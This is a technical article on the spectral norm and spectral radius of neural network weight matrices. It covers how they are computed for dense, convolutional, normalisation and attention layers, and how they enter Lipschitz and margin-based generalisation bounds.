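# Spectral radius and spectral norm of neural network weights: measuring complexity, predicting generalisation and tracking regularisation

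## Spectral radius, spectral norm and the question of generalisation

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Neural networks consist mostly of matrices, whose entries (the weights) change during training. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have used the spectral norms of these matrices to measure how complex a trained network is. They hope this measure can explain why one network does well on new data while another, of the same size and with the same perfect training score, does badly. Much of the literature calls this quantity the "spectral radius of the weights", but the spectral radius is strictly a different quantity, and the difference sometimes matters.

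### Layers, errors and the generalisation gap

A feedforward network, the simplest kind of network, passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W, usually adds a constant vector, and then applies a nonlinear function to every entry. The most common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole sequence would be equivalent to a single layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

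Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels of the training examples. Training error is the share of those examples that the trained network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error, and in practice test error serves as an estimate of the error on new data. A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both sets, so its gap is roughly zero.

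Classical statistical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap using the capacity of the whole class of functions a learning method can choose from, meaning how flexibly that class can fit arbitrary labels. For neural networks, this capacity grows with the number of weights. Once it is large compared with the number of training examples, the bound becomes vacuous, guaranteeing only that the error is below some number above 100%.

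*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary training can use this capacity to fit random labels. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. One network, a reduced version of the image classifier Inception, has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. Trained on the correct labels with no explicit regularisation, it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Trained on random labels, it still reached 100% on the training set but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 points to about 90 with the same architecture, size and training procedure, so the number of parameters cannot explain the difference. The paper also proved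 that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each, which is about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the result is awkward for the classical account. If training could in effect reach only a simple class of functions, the gap between training and test error would be small on any data, so the high test error on random labels would come with high training error. In fact, the training error is low. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that linear regression can reproduce this behaviour, so it is less peculiar to deep networks than it first seemed.

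The experiment leaves open the possibility of a measure that depends on the weights found by training. Sterkenburg and colleagues note Mikhail Belkin's remark that such findings do not yet rule out data-dependent bounds, including margin bounds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, argues that limits on the size of the weights, together with the margin, can give an effective capacity far below what the parameter count suggests. The size of a weight matrix can be measured in several ways.

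### How much a matrix stretches

The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, the largest factor for any direction. It maps the perpendicular vector (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long, the smallest factor for any direction. The two outputs are also perpendicular. Every matrix has such a set of perpendicular directions, and the factors by which it stretches vectors along them are its singular values, here √45 and √5. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, written σ(W), so σ(W) ≈ 6.71.

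The Frobenius norm is a cruder measure, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For W that is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values (45 + 5 = 50), so it is never smaller than the spectral norm.

The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which for W is 50/45 ≈ 1.11. W has an ordinary rank of 2 because it uses both of its directions, but its stable rank is close to 1 because it uses one far more than the other. The matrix that multiplies every vector by 5 has the same Frobenius norm as W and a stable rank of exactly 2. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019) note in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* that the stable rank never exceeds the rank, is less affected by small perturbations of the matrix, and does not change when the whole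 matrix is multiplied by a nonzero number. The stable rank complements the spectral norm, which measures the scale of a matrix, by measuring how its action is spread over directions.

### Spectral radius is a different quantity

The spectral radius ρ(W) of a square matrix W is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The definition uses absolute values because eigenvalues can be complex (a 90-degree rotation of the plane, for instance, has no real eigenvectors). The matrix W above has eigenvalues 3 and 5, so its spectral radius is 5, while its spectral norm is 6.71.

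The spectral radius of a matrix never exceeds its spectral norm, because the norm is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, including an eigenvector. The two are equal for normal matrices (*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, 2025), which include all symmetric matrices. For other matrices, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, the matrix with rows (0, C) and (0, 0), where C is positive, sends (0, 1) to (C, 0), so its spectral norm is C, but both of its eigenvalues are 0, so its spectral radius is 0.

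This makes the eigenvalues of the weight matrices nearly useless for a feedforward network. A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has a non-square weight matrix, which has no eigenvalues. Even when the layers are square, their spectral radii do not limit how much the layers together can amplify an input. If the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (C, 0) is applied before the one just described, the pair multiplies the vector (1, 0) by C², although each matrix has spectral radius 0. Spectral norms do give a limit, because the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms.

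The spectral norm and the spectral radius are related through the matrix WᵀW, the transpose of W times W. This matrix is square and symmetric whatever the shape of W, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of W. The spectral norm of W is therefore the square root of the spectral radius of WᵀW. In the example, WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the spectral norm of W is √45. This relation is probably the most charitable reading of "the spectral radius of the weights", a phrase that nearly always means the largest singular value in papers on feedforward networks. Sandler, Klabjan and Luo (2021), in *Non-Convex Optimization with Spectral Radius Regularization*, describe Yoshida and Miyato's method as one that looks at the spectral radius of the weight matrices, although *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*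 (2017), which introduced the method, penalises the largest singular value. *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) conflates the terms the other way, with the phrase "spectral norm (i.e., principal eigenvalue)". Sandler and colleagues' own regulariser acts on the spectral radius of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. That spectral radius measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained network, not the size of its weight matrices.

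### Where the true spectral radius matters

Eigenvalues do govern what happens when a network applies the same matrix again and again. A recurrent network works like this: it reads a sequence one element at a time and multiplies its internal state by the same weight matrix at every step. Gelfand's formula gives the long-run growth:

ρ(A) = lim ‖Aʳ‖^(1/r) as r → ∞

Here ‖Aʳ‖ is the spectral norm of A multiplied by itself r times (any other matrix norm gives the same limit). Its r-th root is the worst-case growth per step, which equals the spectral norm for one step and approaches the spectral radius over many. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the growth per step is 6.71 over one step, 6.42 over two, 5.42 over ten and 5.04 over a hundred, approaching the spectral radius of 5. For the matrix with rows (0, C) and (0, 0), the first step can stretch a vector by a factor of C, and the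 second always gives zero.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this to explain why recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant events. The gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, passes backwards through the same matrix once per time step. In a network without nonlinearities, a spectral radius below 1 is enough to make the contribution of distant steps vanish, and a spectral radius above 1 is necessary for it to explode. They extend the result to nonlinear networks, where the threshold becomes 1/γ, with γ the steepest slope of the nonlinearity (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid). They state this condition for the largest eigenvalue, but their proof needs the spectral norm to be below 1/γ, which a bound on the eigenvalues does not guarantee. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks*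 (2025) instead states the nonlinear condition for the largest singular value, which is the version the proof supports.

Some matrices fall between the two thresholds because their eigenvalues all have absolute value 1 but their spectral norm is larger. According to *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019), gradients can still explode with these matrices, but polynomially rather than exponentially in the number of steps. *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (2025) shows that under a standard random initialisation the spectral radius approaches 1 from above as the matrix grows, so a recurrent network, which reuses one matrix, becomes unstable sooner than a network whose layers have independently drawn weights. The same mathematics applies to looped transformers, which repeatedly feed a block of layers its own output. *Stability and Generalization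 in Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that when the spectral radius of the block's derivative at its fixed point is below 1, the influence of the starting state decays exponentially.

### Lipschitz constant, margin, weight decay and λ

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a linear layer it is the spectral norm of the weight matrix (Luo, 2025, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*), and for the ReLU it is 1. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward ReLU network. The bound can be loose because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2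 and the second by ½, and the next does the reverse, the product of the spectral norms is 4, but the two matrices together leave the input unchanged. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) calls the product "the Lipschitz constant", and much later work does the same, so a reported Lipschitz constant may be only this upper bound.

The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If a picture of a cat gets 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, the margin is 3. A misclassified picture has a negative margin. Margins are needed because the product of spectral norms can change when the predictions do not. Doubling the last weight matrix (and its bias vector, if it has one) doubles the product and every score, but the highest score is still the highest. Sanyal and colleagues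 give this as a reason why controlling the Lipschitz bound alone cannot guarantee a small generalisation error. Doubling the scores also doubles every margin, so the ratio of the product to the margin does not change. This ratio is also related to how far an input can move without changing its predicted class. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, moving the input by a distance r changes the difference between any two scores by at most √2·L·r, so an example with positive margin m keeps its predicted class for every shift shorter than m/(√2·L).

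Weight decay is the most common form of regularisation, which means changing training to favour simpler solutions. It shrinks every weight a little at each training step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, because the derivative of that penalty with respect to a weight w is λw. (The two differ for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately.) The sum of squared weights in a layer is its squared Frobenius norm, so the penalty depends on all the singular values, not just the largest. It is the same for the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) as for the 2×2 matrix that multiplies every vector by 5, though their spectral norms are 6.71 and 5. Weight decay can have only a slight effect on accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, weight decay on its own raised the test accuracy of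 the small Inception network from 85.75% to 86.03% and lowered that of a network with one hidden layer from 50.51% to 50.39%. They concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

The coefficient λ is the regularisation strength. At λ = 0 there is no decay, and larger values pull the weights harder towards zero. With a learning rate η (the size of each training step), plain gradient descent multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, in addition to the usual update. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 the factor is 0.99995, which on its own would take 20,000 steps to cut a weight to about 37% of its starting value. Papers differ in whether the penalty includes the factor ½ and whether the decay is multiplied by the learning rate, so their values of λ are not always directly comparable. In modern architectures, many layers are followed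 by a normalisation step that rescales their outputs to a standard size. Such a layer is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying its weights by a positive number leaves the network's output unchanged. A larger λ may then shrink the layer's spectral norm without making the function any simpler. The stable rank does not have this problem because it does not depend on the scale of the weights.

Some early evidence suggests that λ affects these quantities. *Learning Neural Networks with Adaptive Regularization* (2019) found a smaller spectral norm in the last layer of networks trained with weight decay, and in *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) the stable rank of a weight matrix fell from 600 to about 1 as the coefficient rose from 0.00001 to 1. But when Bartlett and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, they saw no visible improvement in the margins divided by their spectral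 measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues also caution that theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, so calling an individual model simple because its norm is low does not by itself connect it to generalisation. We therefore need to establish separately whether a small spectral measure goes with good generalisation and whether stronger regularisation makes the measure small.

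## Measuring the largest singular value of each layer

Any linear-algebra library can compute the spectral norm of a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. Convolutions, skip connections, normalisation and attention are harder to measure because it is less obvious which matrix to use, and the usual choice for convolutions gives the wrong value.

### Dense layers and power iteration

A dense layer connects every input to every output, so its operator is its weight matrix W. A singular value decomposition of W returns all the singular values, including the largest, σ(W). Its running time grows with the number of entries times the smaller dimension. The decomposition takes milliseconds for a 784 × 100 matrix, so it is the safest choice for a single measurement of a trained network.

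Measuring during training, at every one of many thousands of updates, calls for something cheaper. Power iteration finds only the largest singular value, and for a matrix of size p × q Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, put its cost at the order of pq operations if the number of steps stays constant. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv. The length of u is the current estimate of σ(W).
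3. Compute Wᵀu, divide it by its own length, and use the result as the new v in step 2.

Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose spectral norm is √45 ≈ 6.7082, and start from v = (1, 0).

| Step | v | Wv | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5.0000 |
| 2 | (0.781, 0.625) | (2.343, 6.247) | 6.6718 |
| 3 | (0.716, 0.698) | (2.147, 6.355) | 6.7078 |

The estimates approach the true value from below and, since v always has length 1, can never exceed it.

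The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the two largest singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. Each step multiplies v by W and then by Wᵀ, which multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value. The ratio of the second component to the first is therefore multiplied by (σ₂/σ₁)² at each step. In the example, this factor is 5/45 = 1/9 and the two components start out equal, so the ratio falls to 1/9, 1/81 and then 1/729.

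If σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, each step multiplies the unwanted component by about 0.98, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes about 115 steps. The estimate of σ₁ is much less affected than the vector, because W stretches any mixture of those two directions by at least σ₂, which is within 1% of σ₁. A slow start is a bigger concern. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent standard normal entries, the first estimate from a random v is about 32, while the spectral norm is about 63.

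*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* uses power iteration to compute its penalty. The paper sets u to Wv, then v to Wᵀu, and then σ to the length of u divided by the length of v. In that order, the steps converge to 1/σ(W) instead of the largest singular value σ(W), so σ should be the length of v divided by the length of u.

In the same paper, Yoshida and Miyato ran one step per training update and found that adequate. This works because they kept v from one update to the next. Each update changes the weights very little, so the old v is already close to the new top direction, and the steps accumulate over training. The estimate can still lag when the second singular value overtakes the first, because the stored v then has almost no component along the new top direction. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound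 on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, also take one step per update, but restart from random vectors once per epoch (one pass through the training data) for reliability.

In more cautious recent work on language models, *PC Layer* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the vectors but runs ten steps per update while training models of up to about a billion weights. The method divides each matrix by its estimated norm, so an estimate that is too low leaves the largest singular value above 1. The paper allows for values up to 1.1, and the values stayed within that limit, so the estimates were at least about 91% of the true norm.

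A single step of power iteration is unreliable on a saved network, because the stored vector has usually not been kept and one step from a random start can give an estimate that is far too low.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small window, often 3 × 3 pixels, across an image and applies the same weights at every position. Each pixel has several numbers, called channels, so the weights form a four-dimensional array, the kernel, with dimensions output channels × input channels × window height × window width. The layer is linear, so it can be written as a matrix, but the matrix is very large. For a 7 × 7 kernel with 3 input and 64 output channels on a 224 × 224 image, Singla and Feizi give its size as 802,816 × 150,528. Storing it in single precision would take about 480 gigabytes.

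The common shortcut, used by Yoshida and Miyato in 2017 and by later regularisation methods, rearranges the kernel into a much smaller matrix, with one row per output channel and one column for every combination of input channel and window position. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) describes an implementation that first extracts the windows and then multiplies each of them by a matrix. The shortcut accounts for the multiplication but not the extraction. Extraction copies each pixel into as many as h·w overlapping windows (for a window of height h and width w), so it can increase the input's norm by a factor of up to √(hw).

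For example, suppose a one-dimensional convolution has kernel (1, 2, 1) and one channel, and acts on a signal of length 4 that wraps around at the ends. The reshaped kernel is a single row with spectral norm √6 ≈ 2.45. But the layer multiplies a constant signal by 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the layer's spectral norm is exactly 4.

Write R for the reshaped matrix. The true norm lies between two multiples of σ(R):

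σ(R) ≤ σ(layer) ≤ √(hw) · σ(R)

Singla and Feizi proved the upper bound for stride 1, where the window moves one pixel at a time. Grishina and colleagues proved the lower bound, which holds because R is a block of the layer's full matrix with the zero columns removed, and no block of a matrix can have a larger spectral norm than the whole. The shortcut is therefore always exact for 1 × 1 windows. For larger windows it can be exact or too low, by a factor of up to 3 for a 3 × 3 window and 7 for a 7 × 7 one. A generalisation bound or robustness guarantee that uses σ(R) in place of the true norm is not valid.

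Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found an efficient way to compute the exact singular values for circular padding, in which a window that runs off one edge of the image takes its missing pixels from the opposite edge. With this padding, a wave that enters the layer leaves it as a wave of the same frequency, and only its strength in each channel changes. The huge matrix therefore splits into one small channel-mixing matrix per frequency. For an n × n image the method has three steps:

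1. Pad each window of weights with zeros to size n × n, and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform, for every pair of input and output channels.
2. For each of the n² frequencies, collect the transformed values into a matrix of size output channels × input channels.
3. Compute the singular values of all n² matrices. Together they are the singular values of the layer, and the largest is σ(layer).

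For the kernel (1, 2, 1) on a signal of length 4, the Fourier transform has absolute values 4, 2, 0 and 2, so the norm is 4, as above. With 64 channels and a 32 × 32 image, the method decomposes 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 instead of one of size 65,536 × 65,536. Sedghi and colleagues implemented the whole procedure in two lines of Python, using the NumPy library, and checked it against decompositions of the full matrix.

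Their code expects the two window dimensions to come first in the kernel array, as in TensorFlow. PyTorch puts them last, so its kernels' axes need reordering. The layers in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) store the Fourier coefficients as the trainable weights, so finding the norm requires no kernel transform and almost no extra computation.

Many real layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, and some use a stride of 2, moving the window two pixels at a time. The (1, 2, 1) kernel has a norm of 3.62 on a zero-padded signal of length 4 and 3.99 on one of length 32, so padding matters mostly when the image is small. Stride matters more than padding. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that treating other kinds of convolution as circular can cause large errors.

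The norms below are for ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Singla and Feizi published the stride-1 norms for a version pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Grishina and colleagues published the norms at the strides the network uses. The reshaped norms are Singla and Feizi's corresponding upper bounds divided by √(hw).

| Layer of ResNet-18 | Reshaped kernel | Exact, stride 1 | Exact, real stride |
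|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, 7 × 7, stride 2 | 4.13 | 15.92 | 8.2 |
| 64 to 64 channels, 3 × 3, stride 1 | 3.11 | 6.01 | 5.99 |
| 64 to 128 channels, 3 × 3, stride 2 | 2.00 | 4.71 | 2.8 |
| 128 to 128 channels, 3 × 3, stride 1 | 2.96 | 4.88 | 4.86 |
| Last layer, 512 to 512 channels, 3 × 3, stride 1 | 2.75 | 7.48 | 6.8 |

Ignoring the stride makes the norm 1.7 to 1.9 times too large in the four main layers with stride 2. The two exact columns agree to within 1% for the early stride-1 layers but differ by about 10% in the last one. Padding probably causes this difference, because the images there are only 7 × 7 and a large share of their pixels lie on the edge.

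The shortcut's estimate is always too low, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 depending on the layer, so no single correction factor can fix it. These errors compound across layers. Over the network's 17 convolutions with windows larger than 1 × 1, the product of the shortcut's estimates is about 130,000 times smaller than the product of the true norms.

The most general remedy is to run power iteration through the layer itself. Applying the layer without its bias gives Wv, and applying the transposed convolution, which deep-learning libraries provide, gives Wᵀu. Both operations use the layer's real padding and stride, and neither builds the large matrix. In Singla and Feizi's timings, this took between 0.03 and 1.04 seconds per layer of ResNet-18, against 0.9 to 16 seconds for the Fourier method. The Fourier method is still better when all the singular values are needed.

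An upper bound that takes little compute is sometimes enough. Singla and Feizi rearrange the kernel into a matrix in four different ways, take the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiply it by √(hw). Grishina and colleagues use a norm of the four-dimensional kernel instead, which gives a bound at least as tight. For the stride-1 layers of ResNet-18, their bound is between 1% and 43% too high. Unlike the shortcut, neither bound underestimates the spectral norm.

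### Biases and residual connections

A layer's bias has no effect on its spectral norm, because the same constant is added to the outputs for any two inputs and cancels in their difference, so it should not be appended to W as an extra column. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), appending the bias (10, 0) would raise the computed norm from 6.71 to 10.54.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + F(x). Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. The identity has constant 1, so the block's constant is at most 1 + σ if F is a single layer with spectral norm σ. If F has several layers, the product of their norms replaces σ. Some blocks put a 1 × 1 convolution on the skip path, and its norm replaces the 1. In ResNet-18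 the three such convolutions have norms of 1.91, 1.22 and 2.05.

Leaving out the skip path can change the bound by many orders of magnitude. Fifty blocks with σ = 0.1 have a bound of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, whereas multiplying the σ values alone gives 10⁻⁵⁰. The bound of 1 + σ per block can still be loose, because F's output may partly cancel the input carried by the skip path. If F multiplies its input by −½, the block halves its input, but the bound is 1.5.

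### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and multiplies by a trained scale. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. At test time they are stored constants, so the layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number, the trained scale divided by the stored standard deviation. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers and W is the preceding layer, the norm to measure is σ(DW). For a convolution, the only change to the Fourier method is to multiply the rows of each frequency's matrix by the entries of D before computing the singular values.

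Measuring D and W separately and multiplying their norms gives a looser upper bound than measuring DW directly. If W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and D multiplies the first output by 2 and the second by ½, then σ(DW) is 6.38, but σ(D)·σ(W) is 13.42. Measuring W alone is worse, because when normalisation follows the layer, rescaling W changes σ(W) but not the normalised output.

Sedghi and colleagues note that batch normalisation's trained scales make it harder to control the norm of the layer before them, because the scales can grow to compensate. Grishina and colleagues therefore measured the combined norm of each convolution and its batch normalisation. When they penalised the convolutions' norms in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the combined norm also fell in every layer, so the scales had not cancelled the penalty's effect.

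Layer normalisation, which transformers use, divides each input by its own standard deviation, so no fixed matrix represents it. It is extremely sensitive when inputs are very small, and its steepest slope is 1/√ε times the largest trained scale, where ε is a small constant added to the variance to avoid division by zero. With ε = 0.00001, this gives a bound of about 316 times that scale per layer, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

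### Embeddings and attention

A language model begins with an embedding table that holds one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Looking up a token is the same as multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1 in it, so the table has a spectral norm. But that norm is a poor measure of how much the lookup's output changes when one token replaces another. If all 50,000 tokens had the same vector a, swapping tokens would change nothing, yet the spectral norm would be √50,000 ≈ 224 times the length of a. It makes more sense to treat the embedded vectors as the network's input and start the product of spectral norms after the table. If the model reuses the table at the end to score possible next tokens, the table acts there as an ordinary dense layer, and its norm should be included in the product.

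An attention layer uses three weight matrices to turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for a token is the weighted average of the values. Luo and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of the softmax is ½, but this does not bound the layer's Lipschitz constant, because the scores are products of the input with itself.

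Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded, so no product of spectral norms can supply one. For example, let three tokens be the numbers 0, t and −t, and let all three weight matrices be the number 1, so that every spectral norm is 1. The first token's scores are all 0, so it weights the three values equally and its output is 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a tiny number a, its scores become roughly 0, at and −at. It then gives more weight to the token with the same sign as a, and its output becomes about a(1 + 2t²)/3. The output's sensitivity to a is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases.

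If its inputs are bounded, an attention layer has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on the bound. Layer normalisation before the attention layer provides such a bound. The norms of a transformer's weight matrices are still worth recording to follow training, but their product is not an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Checklist of mistakes

Two quick tests catch many errors. The spectral norm of a matrix is at least the Euclidean norm of its longest row or column and at most its Frobenius norm. For any two distinct inputs, the distance between the network's outputs divided by the distance between the inputs must not exceed the claimed Lipschitz bound.

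| Mistake | How it shows in the numbers |
|---|---|
| Using eigenvalues instead of singular values | An error for non-square matrices; otherwise often a value below the longest row (5 against 6.40 for the example matrix) |
| Too few power steps from a random start | The value changes with the random seed and rises when more steps run |
| Dividing the lengths the wrong way in power iteration | Doubling the weights halves the result |
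| Reshaping the kernel of a convolution | 1 × 1 layers agree with power iteration through the layer, but larger windows come out too low |
| Ignoring the stride | Only the layers that shrink the image come out too high, by nearly a factor of 2 in ResNet-18 |
| Passing the kernel's axes in the wrong order | The Fourier method does not return n² sets of singular values, each as long as the smaller channel count |
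| Combining the kernel's Frobenius norm with the layer's spectral norm | A stable rank below 1, which is impossible (0.375 for the (1, 2, 1) kernel on length 4, where the right value is 1.5) |
| Leaving out skip paths | The product collapses towards zero with depth while the network still responds to its input |
| Leaving out batch normalisation | Multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 10 and updating the stored statistics to match multiplies the measure by 10, with the same predictions |
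| Multiplying many norms in single precision | The result is infinity or exactly zero; adding the logarithms avoids this |

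## From layer norms to a generalisation bound

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on how much a feedforward ReLU network can magnify the difference between two inputs. Bartlett and colleagues turn this product into a guarantee about performance on new data by dividing it by the margin of the predictions and multiplying it by a correction that depends on the shape of the weight matrices.

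### Why the norms multiply

Suppose a network F has L layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, and let x and x′ be two inputs. Each matrix Wᵢ makes the distance between them at most σ(Wᵢ) times as large, and the ReLU never increases it, so the limits multiply:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ σ(W_L) ⋯ σ(W₂) · σ(W₁) · ‖x − x′‖

Suppose a network has three 100 × 100 layers, ReLUs after the first two, and no biases. Each weight matrix is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths) times a number, which is 2 for the first layer, 1.5 for the second and 3 for the third. These numbers are the spectral norms and their product is 9, so two outputs are never more than nine times as far apart as their inputs.

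Other nonlinearities can add their own factors. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window of an image, has Lipschitz constant 1 if the windows do not overlap. If each value can fall in up to m windows, Bartlett and colleagues bound the constant by √m, which is 3 for a 3 × 3 window that moves one pixel at a time.

The true Lipschitz constant may be smaller than the product. A ReLU network is linear on each region of input space where the same ReLUs are active, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the matrices of these regions (*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, 2018). Most networks have too many regions to list, since even the 200 ReLUs in the example allow up to 2²⁰⁰ on-off patterns. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can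 do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The product needs only one norm per layer. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, but notes that it can be overly conservative. One reason is that the product is the same for any nonlinearity with slopes between −1 and 1, whereas ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1.

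The spectral norm of the single matrix W_L⋯W₁ is never larger than the product of the layers' norms, but it is not a valid substitute for that product because it ignores the nonlinearities. For example, let the first layer compute a·x and −a·x for some nonzero vector a, and let the second layer add the two results after the ReLU. The network computes |a·x|, but the product of its two weight matrices is zero.

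### Dividing by the margin

Multiplying the last matrix of the example by 10 raises the product from 9 to 90 and makes every margin ten times larger, but it changes no predictions. Only the ratio of the product to the margin is therefore informative.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses this to show that a bound with a margin but no norms cannot be right. If the gap shrank in proportion to 1/γ, where γ is a margin that all the training examples reach, then multiplying the last layer of any network that fits its training set by a million would multiply γ by a million and guarantee almost no error on new data. But Zhang and colleagues' network trained on random labels fits its training set and has a test error of about 90%. When the bound includes the norms, the same multiplication raises the numerator and the denominator equally, so the bound does not change.

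In a ReLU network, doubling W₁ and halving W₂ also leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). If the first layer has a bias vector, it must double too. In the example, the norms change from 2, 1.5 and 3 to 4, 0.75 and 3. Their product is still 9, but the sum of their squares rises from 15.25 to 25.56. Giving all three layers the norm 9^(1/3) ≈ 2.08 would lower the sum to 12.98, the least possible for this product.

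Layers in a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the function, so the norm of a single layer means little on its own, and a fall in the sum of squared norms need not mean that the function has become less sensitive. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of proofs that first rescale the layers to equal spectral norms, which changes neither the function nor the complexity measure. Stanford's lecture notes *CS 229M Scribing 8 Feb* replace a measure that changes under such rescaling with one that does not, and obtain a better bound for two-layer networks.

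### The spectral complexity

The measure that Bartlett and colleagues call spectral complexity, written R_A, is

R_A = (ρ₁s₁ · ρ₂s₂ ⋯ ρ_L s_L) · [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

Its terms are:

- sᵢ is the spectral norm σ(Wᵢ) of layer i.
- ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearity after layer i, which is 1 for the ReLU. The product in the round brackets is therefore the Lipschitz bound derived above.
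- bᵢ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of Wᵢ − Mᵢ. Each row of Wᵢ holds the incoming weights of one output unit.
- Mᵢ is a reference matrix that the user must fix before seeing the data. For an ordinary network it can be zero. For a residual network the identity is more sensible, because a layer that does nothing then has bᵢ = 0.

When the reference matrices are zero, the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ does not depend on the scale of the layer, so multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing another by the same constant leaves R_A unchanged. With nonzero reference matrices, this rescaling can change R_A, because a rescaled matrix may lie further from its reference.

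People often describe the correction factor in square brackets as a count of the directions each layer uses, which is roughly right. For a layer with h outputs and a zero reference matrix, bᵢ/sᵢ lies between √r and √(h·r), where r is the stable rank. Where it falls in that range depends on how evenly the weights are spread over the output units.

The example shows both effects. An orthogonal matrix times s has 100 rows of length s, so the ratio is 100 for every layer. The correction is (3 · 100^(2/3))^(3/2) ≈ 520, and R_A is 9 · 520 ≈ 4,677.

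If each layer is instead a rank-one matrix s·uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors, the spectral norms stay the same. When all 100 entries of u equal 0.1, every row has length 0.1·s, the ratio is 10, and R_A is ten times smaller. When u has a single nonzero entry, only one row is nonzero and R_A falls by another factor of ten.

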